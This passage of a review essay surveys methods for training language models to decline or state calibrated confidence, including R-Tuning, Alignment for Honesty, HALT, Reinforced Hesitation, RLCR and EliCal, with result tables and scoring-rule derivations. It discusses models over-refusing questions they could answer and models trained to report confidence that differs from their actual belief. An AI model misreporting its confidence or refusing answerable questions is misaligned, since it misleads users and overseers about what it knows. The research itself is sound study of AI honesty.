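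Someone also has to decide which answers are correct. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for propaganda or censorship, or that a mistaken consensus could become fixed. Evaluators need to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021, groups of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but we can no longer safely assume this. The case for public checking is therefore strongest for short factual questions with undisputed answers.

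Developers already evaluate refusals on questions that models fail to answer correctly. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, calculates the share of these responses in which the model declined. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so the report plots this rate against a separate measure of what the model knows. All six Jais 3 models declined in most of these cases, while most of the open models and two of the three frontier models in the comparison nearly always guessed.

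### R-Tuning

Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2023 to address a problem they saw in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers usually train a model on questions paired with reference answers, whether or not the model learned the relevant facts in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues argued that this teaches the model to guess, because it always has to give an answer and never sees an example of admitting ignorance.

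They put a training question in a "certain" set if the model's single answer was right and in an "uncertain" set if it was wrong. For short-answer questions, they counted an answer as right if the reference answer appeared in its first few tokens. Labeling the sets this way assumes that a model that gets a question wrong is unsure of it, which is the point in dispute.

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the reference answer and adds a statement of certainty, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that is closer to abstention. For the uncertain set, it replaces the reference answer with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known." They trained LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on simple factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. These are the results per 100 questions:

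| Test questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas as in training | Ordinary fine-tuning | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Same subject areas as in training | R-Tuning with replacement | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| New subject areas | Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| New subject areas | R-Tuning with replacement | 23 | 7 | 70 |

The variant removed more than four fifths of the errors, but also more than two fifths of the right answers. Some of that loss may have come from training on fewer reference answers, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues preferred the version that keeps them.

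Models trained with the main version also refused 87% to 99% of questions with no right answer, such as one about the lifespan of an animal that doesn't exist, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. They had apparently learned something more general than which topics in the training data were difficult.

R-Tuning became a standard point of comparison. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose it partly because it was widely used, and in August 2026 Asaria and colleagues still described correctness labels as the usual way to teach abstention. Reinforcement learning can use the same answer keys, as in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), where the model loses points for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know".

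### Alignment for Honesty

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, turned the idea into a formal objective. Taking their definition from the *Analects* of Confucius, they call a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and admits that it doesn't know the others. They first give each response $y$ to a question $x$ a value $c(x,y)$, which is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

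They then need a function $k(x)$ that equals 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. They base it on the expected accuracy over $m$ sampled responses:

$$k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[c(x,y_i) = 1] \geq \tau \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value function for honesty multiplies the two, and is 1 if the product is 1 and 0 if it is anything else:

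$$v(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\,k(x)\,c(x,y) = 1\,]$$

A response therefore scores 1 if it correctly answers a known question or declines an unknown one. A wrong answer always scores 0. A right answer to an unknown question also scores 0, so in principle a lucky guess gets no credit. In the main experiments, however, Yang and colleagues took ten samples and set $\tau$ to 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough to make a question "known".

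They trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B, another Meta model, on 8,000 trivia questions in several ways. The simplest method trains the model to answer a known question with one of its own correct responses and an unknown one with a fixed apology. Another method also gives the answers to known questions a phrase that reflects the expected accuracy, such as "I'm fairly confident that". A third makes each of the ten samples a separate training example, keeping the right answers and replacing the wrong ones with the apology. A question the model gets right nine times in ten appears nine times with an answer and once with the apology.

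To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues compare the model's responses before and after training. Let $N_{w \to d}$ be the number of questions that the model got wrong before and declines afterwards, and use $r$ for right answers in the same way. Then

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{N_{w \to d} + N_{d \to d}}{N_{w \to d} + N_{d \to d} + N_{w \to w} + N_{d \to w}}$$

$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{N_{r \to d}}{N_{r \to r} + N_{r \to w} + N_{r \to d}}$$

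$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness})$$

Prudence is the share of questions that the model now declines, out of those it failed to answer correctly both before and after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions it originally answered correctly that it now declines. A model that answers everything or declines everything gets an honesty score of 50%. The table shows the results on trivia questions, in per cent.

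| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Answer or apology | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Answer with a confidence phrase, or apology | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| One example per sampled answer | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The two methods that gave the model more information about expected accuracy did best. The one with the highest honesty score also made the model decline to answer about 16% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, or roughly 117 of every 1,000 questions in the test.

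Yang and colleagues also asked the model who wrote scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have seen. The original model never declined. The simplest method raised the refusal rate to 34%, and the method with one example per sample raised it to 86%. Training transferred much less well to multiple-choice questions, where the latter method's prudence was only 9.5%. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data raised prudence to 79%, but the model then declined 45% of the questions it had originally got right.

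### Correctness as a stand-in for knowledge

None of these scores uses the model's confidence, so a firmly held false belief counts the same as a fabrication. Yet Yang and colleagues agree that honesty means saying what one believes, and that it differs from truthfulness. They use correctness as a stand-in for what a model knows, which is harder to observe.

Their justification is a hypothesis about where errors come from. When a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, they expect that it more often made the answer up than believes it. They contrast such questions with those in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where a model may well have learned the false answer. They also assume that models seldom lie unless prompted to, and that what a model has learned mostly matches the facts.

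One of their examples fits the hypothesis well. They asked the model which orchestral conductor had married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. The right answer is Daniel Barenboim. The model first answered John Gielgud, who was an actor, and three further samples gave Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis. The model had no settled belief about who it was, and after training it declined to answer.

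Yang and colleagues did not test how often this holds. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, having had GPT-3.5 answer their training questions repeatedly. On the simple factual questions, its answers varied more where LLaMA-13B had been wrong (entropy 0.74) than where it had been right (0.44). On a dataset about whether evidence supports a claim, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.27. Since GPT-3.5 is a different model, this mainly shows that wrong answers tend to fall on difficult questions in some datasets but not in others. Xu and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either, because the share of errors they counted as high-confidence varied too much with the measure. The hypothesis seems reasonable for obscure facts, but the exceptions are probably too common to ignore.

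Yang and colleagues call these exceptions faithful hallucinations because the output matches what the model has learned. They think developers would have to give the model an outside source or edit its knowledge to remove them. Yona and colleagues say something similar about honest mistakes, so the two groups disagree less about honesty than about whether a training label has to treat such errors differently.

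### Partial answers

Both early methods give a question a single label, which works badly for a biography with ten claims or a proof that goes wrong near the end. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, apply correctness labels to parts of an answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Show the pretrained model four example questions with answers, and have it answer each training question several times.
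2. Split each response into fragments: single facts in biographies, steps in mathematics, sentences in medical answers and lines in computer code.
3. Give a larger model, Llama3-405B, the reference answer or a relevant Wikipedia article, and have it find the errors.
4. In biographies, where the facts are largely independent, delete the wrong ones. In the other subjects, where each step depends on earlier ones, cut the response at the first error and write "Unsure from here".
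5. Fine-tune the original model on the edited responses.

Developers can make the model more or less cautious by choosing which sampled response to edit. In one example from *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, the question is what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious target stops after calculating the triangle's area, because the sample it was edited from went wrong at the next step. The least cautious target gives the whole solution. The cautious setting trains the model to stop before a step that it sometimes gets right, much as a higher $\tau$ would.

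Correctness here is the share of fragments in a response that were right, and completeness is the number of right fragments divided by the number needed for a full answer. Across four models and four subjects, HALT raised correctness by 15% on average. It also raised the F1 score, which combines correctness and completeness, by 4% over the comparison methods. A single Llama3-70B model, trained cautiously on all four subjects, reached 87% correctness, against 51% after standard fine-tuning.

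The model's answers were mostly correct but only 25% complete, about half the level after standard fine-tuning. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task, since a short, reliable biography is useful but half a computer program may not be.

Partial answers seem better than refusing whole questions. For Llama3-70B, HALT had a higher F1 score in all four subjects than an earlier method that either answers a question in full or declines it. The largest gap was in coding, where HALT scored 0.41 and the earlier method scored 0.19. Standard fine-tuning scored slightly higher than HALT on coding, at 0.44, and about the same on mathematics and medicine.

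The labels depend on how well the larger model finds errors. In a check of 300 responses per subject, it misjudged an average of 0.27 of the 9.6 facts in a biography, but 1.14 of the 7.9 lines in a piece of code, so about one line of code in seven had the wrong label.

A variant of HALT marks doubtful fragments as "Uncertain" instead of leaving them out, which keeps the response complete. Correctness labels can therefore train a model to hedge as well as to decline. Franzmeyer and colleagues say they want a model to respond according to its internal confidence, but their labels come entirely from reference answers. Like Yang and colleagues, they use correctness as a proxy for the model's internal state.

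### Disowning a belief

This approximation fails when a model firmly believes something false. Suppose a model is sure the answer is "hydrogen", and training teaches it to say "I don't know" without making it any less confident. The developer has then trained it to misreport its belief. Whether such training makes a model less honest about other things is an empirical question, but labeling "I don't know" as the right response in this case conflicts with the ordinary meaning of honesty.

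It may also conflict with how models understand assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined what language models would expect a fictional speaker, Robin, to say as her evidence and beliefs varied. Nearly all the models expected her to assert that a walkway was unsafe if she believed it, even against her evidence. None expected her to assert a truth that she neither believed nor had evidence for. Most models' answers fitted the rule that people assert only what they believe. But these expectations may not govern what models say about themselves, and declining to assert a belief doesn't break the rule.

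Defenders of the correctness-based label can reply that "I don't know" is true whenever the model's answer is wrong. In philosophy, as *Belief in the Machine* (2024) explains, knowledge requires truth as well as belief, so a model that is wrong about the gas doesn't know which gas it is, however confident it may be. But saying "I don't know" is still dishonest if the model believes it knows the answer.

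Whether the reply is true also depends on its wording. Asaria and colleagues used "I'm not sure" as the target, which is a statement about confidence and is false when the model is confident. The same goes for "I am unsure" in R-Tuning and "Unsure from here" in HALT.

Appealing to what a model knows doesn't clearly favour the correctness-based label. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) gives a definition under which a model knows something if it is true and the model believes it, where belief requires high confidence and agreement with related beliefs. A lucky guess is not a belief, so it is not knowledge. "I don't know" would then be true both of the hydrogen answer and of a birthday that the model happened to guess. The correctness-based label is right only about the hydrogen answer, and the belief-based label only about the birthday.

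Another reply appeals to the rules of assertion. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several that philosophers have proposed. If people should assert only what is true, or only what they know, a model shouldn't say "hydrogen", even sincerely. A looser rule, that people may assert whatever they believe they know, would let the model say it. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule, and even the stricter ones only give the model a reason not to say "hydrogen". They don't permit it to make a false statement about its own confidence.

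*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. On this view, a model loses nothing of value when it stops expressing a false belief. This is a good reason to correct the belief, but an "I don't know" training label that changes only what the model says leaves the false belief in place.

A more practical answer is to keep the correctness-based label but train the model to decline without mentioning what it believes, for example by saying "I won't answer this question". A model that makes no statement can't be dishonest under Evans and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues used a fairly similar refusal, in which the model apologizes and says it is not able to provide an answer. Changing the refusal this way seems to meet the objection about honesty, but people overseeing the model could no longer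 treat refusals as reports of doubt.

Finally, training on "I don't know" labels might change the model's confidence as well as its words. Suppose a model is often confidently wrong about chemical reactions. After enough of these labels, it might learn that its confidence is a poor guide on such questions, and its refusals would then be sincere. This requires some feature that distinguishes these questions from others. If a misconception is isolated and looks like any other confident answer, the model can memorise the refusal for that one question but can't generalise it to new ones.

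## The case for correcting the model's confidence first

If training can change a model's confidence as well as its words, developers can correct its confidence first. On this third view, they use right and wrong answers to teach the model how often it is right, then let it answer or decline based on its corrected confidence. The training signal is correctness, as in R-Tuning, but the model declines because it is unsure, as in the belief-based recipe.

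In principle, correcting the model's confidence first handles both disputed cases. A model with accurate confidence would decline to guess a stranger's birthday, even if its guess would have been right. It might also come to doubt that the gas is hydrogen, and sincerely decline that question too.

### When an answer is worth giving

How sure the model needs to be depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and declining scores nothing. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

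$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when $\lambda = 1$, because it can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It should decline when $\lambda = 9$, because it can expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1). With $\lambda = 0$, as on most benchmarks, a model should always guess.

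The developer therefore chooses how bad an error is, which determines the cutoff. Asaria and colleagues had to choose directly what fraction of the training questions to label "I don't know".

The threshold also leads to different behaviour from correctness-based labels. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions of some kind correctly, but its confidence is no higher on those than on the rest. The correctness-based rule labels the other 40% "I don't know", and fine-tuning on that mixture trains the model to decline some of the questions more or less at random. With $\lambda = 1$ the model would do better to answer them all, and with $\lambda = 9$ to decline them all.

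The threshold doesn't work if the model's estimate of $p$ is wrong. If the model is 95% confident on those same questions, it will answer them even at $\lambda = 9$ and lose an average of three points per question. Developers therefore need to correct the model's confidence before they can rely on the threshold.

### Training with a penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* introduced Reinforced Hesitation in November 2025, a method that uses the three scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training problem, a program compares its final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the attempts that earned high rewards more likely. The model never states how confident it is, and has to learn from the rewards alone when an answer is worth the risk.

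The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and 80,000 logic puzzles about groups of five to seven people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model with each of six penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles but 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle, which avoids a negative score but makes the model useless.

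The run with a penalty of 10 gives some idea of what the models were learning. About 80 steps into training, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, it declined only 10% of them but still more than 95% of the harder ones. A model that was only becoming more reluctant to answer would not have started answering the easier puzzles again.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table show the average score per problem with a penalty of 1 or 10 points per error.

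| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors but only one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it to 10 removed three or four more errors per 100 problems but also about 25 right answers. The higher penalty is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

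*Honesty over Accuracy* tested the simpler approach of telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide whether to answer. The test gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties of between 1 and 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with that record loses about nine points per question, while declining every question would score zero.

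Training a single model to adjust to a stated penalty also had limited success. The researchers varied the penalty during training on mathematics and included it in each prompt. The model declined to answer more often at higher penalties, but its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. For now, a developer who uses this method probably has to choose the penalty for errors before training.

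A developer can also combine the separate models, for example by giving each problem first to the model with the highest penalty and passing it to the next one whenever a model declines. This method got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts, while taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91.1%. Passing problems along uses less computation but loses most of the caution, since about 10% of the final answers were wrong.

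### Why reporting the true confidence scores best

Another approach trains the model to state its confidence as a number, and leaves the threshold to whoever uses the model. The reward then has to make it worthwhile to state the right number. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S(q, a)$ be the score for stating a confidence of $q$. This is a proper scoring rule if, for every probability $p$, the expected score

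$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

is highest when $q = p$. A model can't expect to gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence under such a rule.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With a minus sign, so that higher is better, it is $S(q,a) = -(q-a)^2$. A model that believes its answer has a 0.9 chance of being right expects

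$$-0.9(1-q)^2 - 0.1q^2 = -0.09 - (q-0.9)^2$$

The last term is zero if the model states 0.9 and negative otherwise. Stating 0.9 gives an expected score of −0.09, compared with −0.10 for claiming certainty and −0.25 for stating 0.5.

Many rules that look natural lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between confidence and outcome, the same model's expected score would be −0.18 for stating 0.9 and −0.10 for claiming certainty, so it would score higher by exaggerating.

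A proper scoring rule is not enough on its own, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$ of being right and honestly states its confidence as $q = p$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

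Damani and colleagues prove that this works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough. It can fail for the logarithmic score, which is proper but has unbounded penalties. With one point for a right answer, a model that has an even chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would score $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. It would get a higher score, 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

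### What the trained confidence is worth

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs of text and required combining facts from two of them. In two thirds of the training examples, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs, so the model had to detect when information was missing. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a confidence between 0 and 1. They rewarded a comparison model only for right answers.

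The table shows results on new questions from the same dataset (HotpotQA) and average results over six datasets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

| | Before training | Reward for right answers only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
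| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without a written analysis.

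On unfamiliar datasets, a calibration error of 0.21 is still too high for a strict threshold. Stated confidence that is off by that much can't reliably indicate whether the model has a 90% chance of being right. A second experiment trained the model on mathematics and found a similar result, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

RLCR also improved calibration more than discrimination. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, close to the 0.71 at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold about half of its right answers. The comparison model's token probabilities were badly calibrated but had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72. Correcting a model's confidence lets the developer set a sensible threshold for answering, but many right answers may still fall below it.

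Training a model to decide when to decline may also work better than applying a threshold to its stated confidence afterwards. *Honesty over Accuracy* compared Reinforced Hesitation on mathematics with an RLCR-style model that declined whenever its stated confidence was below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The two did about equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized. But Reinforced Hesitation needs a new training run for each penalty, while a user can change a confidence threshold at any time.

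### Calibrating with few reference answers

Both methods need a reference answer for every training question, which gives up one of the practical advantages of belief-based labels. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, found a way to recover most of it. They argue that correctness labels do two jobs in this kind of training, since they teach a model to express confidence at all and also bring that confidence into line with the facts. The first job doesn't need reference answers. Their method, EliCal (elicitation, then calibration), separates the two:

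1. Take the model's most likely answer to each question, sample 20 more answers, and record the share that agree with it in meaning.
2. Train the model to predict this share from the question alone, before it writes an answer. This stage uses more than 560,000 questions and no reference answers.
3. For about 1,000 questions, compare the sampled answers with reference answers and record the share that are right.
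4. Continue training on these questions, with the share of right answers as the new target.

Suppose 12 of the 20 samples agree with the model's main answer, but only 5 of the 20 samples are right. The first stage trains the model to predict 0.6, and the second trains it to predict 0.25. Both stages minimise the squared error of the prediction, so the best prediction is the expected share, as with the Brier score. A single lucky answer raises the second target by only 0.05.

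Ni and colleagues tested EliCal on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. As an upper bound, they used training on correctness labels for all 560,000 questions, which beat the best training-free method by more than 17%. EliCal reached about 98% of that bound with 1,000 labels, 0.18% of the total. It also generalized better than training on correctness labels alone when tested on MMLU, whose multiple-choice academic questions differ from the trivia-style questions in training.

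This works because agreement between samples was already closely related to accuracy. The models were generally overconfident, but they were mostly right on the questions where their samples agreed most. A thousand labels can teach a model to lower its confidence in general, or on some recognisable kinds of question, but they are unlikely to reveal which of its confident answers are isolated misconceptions.

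### Tests that state their penalties

Developers have little reason to train any of these behaviours if the tests they care about reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes "open rubrics", tests that state how they score errors. Test designers might add to a question that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for errors, they would tell the model to make its best guess.

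Penalizing errors is an old idea in testing, but a model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how much an error matters. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than giving a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. They mostly used an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and declining earns $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If declining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

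Instructions in the prompt can change which of two models gets more answers right. One comparison used two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts. Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong because it declined most of the questions. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

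In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they are not. When the prompt says that errors carry no penalty, the model instead picks the better of the two answers. Each cell in the table gives the average SimpleQA score without the method and then with it.

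| Model | Scoring not stated, errors cost nothing | Scoring stated, errors cost nothing | Scoring stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the method reduces errors but also lowers every model's score, whereas it raises every score when the scoring rule is stated. The gains when wrong answers carry no penalty are small and don't involve declining to answer, but they mean a developer no longer has to accept a worse headline result.

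The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, unlike those in *Honesty over Accuracy*. This may be because they were newer, and a model may also detect a gap in its knowledge of obscure facts more easily than a mistake in its own working. But they still declined far too rarely. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave, respectively, were right. Telling a model the threshold is useful only if its confidence is accurate, which supports correcting the confidence first.

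Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Their scoring also does not account for an answer hedged with "I would guess", which Yona and colleagues would prefer to a refusal.

They also warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and always states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it will still mislead users who ignore the low confidence. RLCR's extra point for a right answer is meant to prevent models from behaving this way.

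### A changed belief or a changed report

Under a proper scoring rule, a model minimizes the penalty it expects by stating its actual confidence. A model that is 98% sure the gas is hydrogen expects to lose only about 0.02 points on the Brier score if it states 0.98, and more if it states anything else. But training calculates the penalty from the reference answer, which in this case isn't hydrogen. The penalty is 0.98², or about 0.96, for stating 0.98, compared with 0.25 for stating 0.5 and zero for stating 0. Training therefore pushes the model to state less confidence than it has.

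Damani and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote. Once a model has given an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so its objective chance of being right is 1 or 0. Any value in between reflects the limits of the model's information or computing power. The objective chance for the hydrogen answer is 0. Training should settle on a higher number only if the model can't distinguish this question from others that it gets right. If the model is right on 60% of the questions where it was 98% sure, and it can't tell which of them it is more likely to get right, the rewards push its stated confidence on all of them towards 60%.

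The stated confidence could fall in two ways. The model may learn that it is often wrong about such things and become less sure that the gas is hydrogen. Stating 0.6 or saying "I'm not sure" would then be honest. Or the model may favour hydrogen as strongly as before and learn only that stating lower numbers earns more reward on this kind of question. Its stated confidence would then match how often it is right, but not how sure it is that the gas is hydrogen.

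The reward depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the reference answer, so two models that give the same answers with the same stated confidence receive the same reward, whatever happens inside them. Reinforced Hesitation has the same limitation, except that the model can refuse to answer instead of stating its confidence.

EliCal shows how much a model's confidence score can differ from the confidence its answers suggest. Ni and colleagues freeze the model's original weights and add a small set of new ones, including an output for the confidence score. With the new weights switched off, the model gives the same answers as before. It might answer "hydrogen" in all 20 samples while the added output gives 0.3. The low score is a useful warning for a developer, but the added output resembles the forecaster in Levinstein and Herrmann's example, who makes good predictions from an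 uncle's bad tips without sharing the uncle's beliefs.

Good calibration also can't show whether a model is reporting its own confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the comparison model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.66, both close to the results for RLCR. Although the second network started from the same base model, it was judging another model's answers, so it can't have been reporting confidence in an answer of its own. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. This gap may mean that a model has some advantage in judging its own answers, although differences in training could also explain it.

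The model's other behaviour is better evidence. If it has become less sure about hydrogen, its answers should vary more when the question is repeated, and it should be less willing to rely on hydrogen in later reasoning or to bet on it, as in Smolin and Wilder's tests. Damani and colleagues made one such check. When the RLCR model gave several different answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should if only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more than 1. This is some evidence of a coherent degree of belief on familiar questions, but it compares the model's reports only with one another. To find out whether the belief changed, a developer also has to test what the model does when nobody asks how confident it is. Experiments with labels that contradict a model's beliefs come closer to doing this.

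## Whether the two targets produce different models

The honesty and accuracy targets give opposite labels to questions that the model gets confidently wrong or guesses correctly. Those labels can produce different models only if the model can tell these questions apart from others.

### One policy from two sets of labels

Suppose a model answers 1,000 training questions, and its confidence is either high or low with nothing in between:

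| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | 550 | 100 | 85% |
| The model is unsure | 150 | 200 | 43% |

The belief-based target labels the 350 questions the model is unsure about "I don't know", and the correctness-based target gives that label to the 300 it answers wrongly. The targets disagree on 250 questions (100 confident errors and 150 lucky guesses), which is a quarter of the training set, so one might expect them to produce quite different models.

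Now suppose that the model has only its confidence to go on when it decides whether to answer. It has to treat all the confident questions alike and all the unsure ones alike. The belief-based labels are identical within each group, so the model learns to answer the confident questions and decline the unsure ones. The correctness-based labels are mixed within each group, so the best policy depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs as much as a right answer earns ($\lambda = 1$), the average score for answering is

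$$\text{confident: } \frac{550 - 100}{650} \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{unsure: } \frac{150 - 200}{350} \approx -0.14$$

The model again does best by answering the questions it is confident about and declining the ones it is unsure about. This earns 450 points, compared with 400 for answering everything. Following the correctness-based labels exactly would earn 700, but the model can't do that because its confidence doesn't fully distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

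Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Both targets therefore lead to this policy for any penalty between 0.75 and 5.5 points.

Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit penalty, but it gives a similar result. It trains the model to reproduce the mix of labels. With correctness-based labels, the model would answer a confident question with a probability of about 0.85 and an unsure one with a probability of about 0.43. If the developer always takes the more probable option, the policy is the same as before. If the developer samples responses instead, the model answers about 700 questions and gets 170 of them wrong, because it declines some confident questions and answers some unsure ones roughly at random. Two models could therefore behave differently in a test even if neither is better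 at identifying its errors.

### How the policies can come apart

A high penalty for errors separates the two policies if the model is overconfident. With $\lambda = 9$, answering the 650 confident questions would score 550 − 900 = −350, so a model trained with this penalty learns to decline everything. If the model's confidence on those questions is 0.95, a belief-based rule with the matching cutoff of 0.9 would still have it answer all of them. The difference comes from miscalibration, since the model would decline them under both policies if its confidence were 0.85. A developer could probably correct much of the miscalibration with a small set of labelled questions, as Ni and colleagues did with 1,000.

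The model may also have information about its errors that its confidence doesn't reflect. Suppose 120 of the 650 questions it answers confidently are about chemical reactions, and it gets 80 of those wrong. Correctness-based labels would teach it to decline questions on this topic. It would then answer 530 questions with 20 errors, instead of 650 with 100. Belief-based labels would train it to answer all 120, so they wouldn't teach it to treat this topic differently.

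Finally, the model may memorise the training questions. With correctness-based labels, it could learn to answer the 700 questions it got right and decline the other 300, even if the confident errors have nothing in common. With belief-based labels, it would still make 100 errors. But a memorised refusal helps little with a new question, so this difference should mostly disappear outside the training set.

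A fair comparison therefore needs new test questions. It also needs the models to answer a similar share of them, because a model that answers only the easiest questions will make fewer errors whichever labels it learned from.

### A comparison at matched coverage

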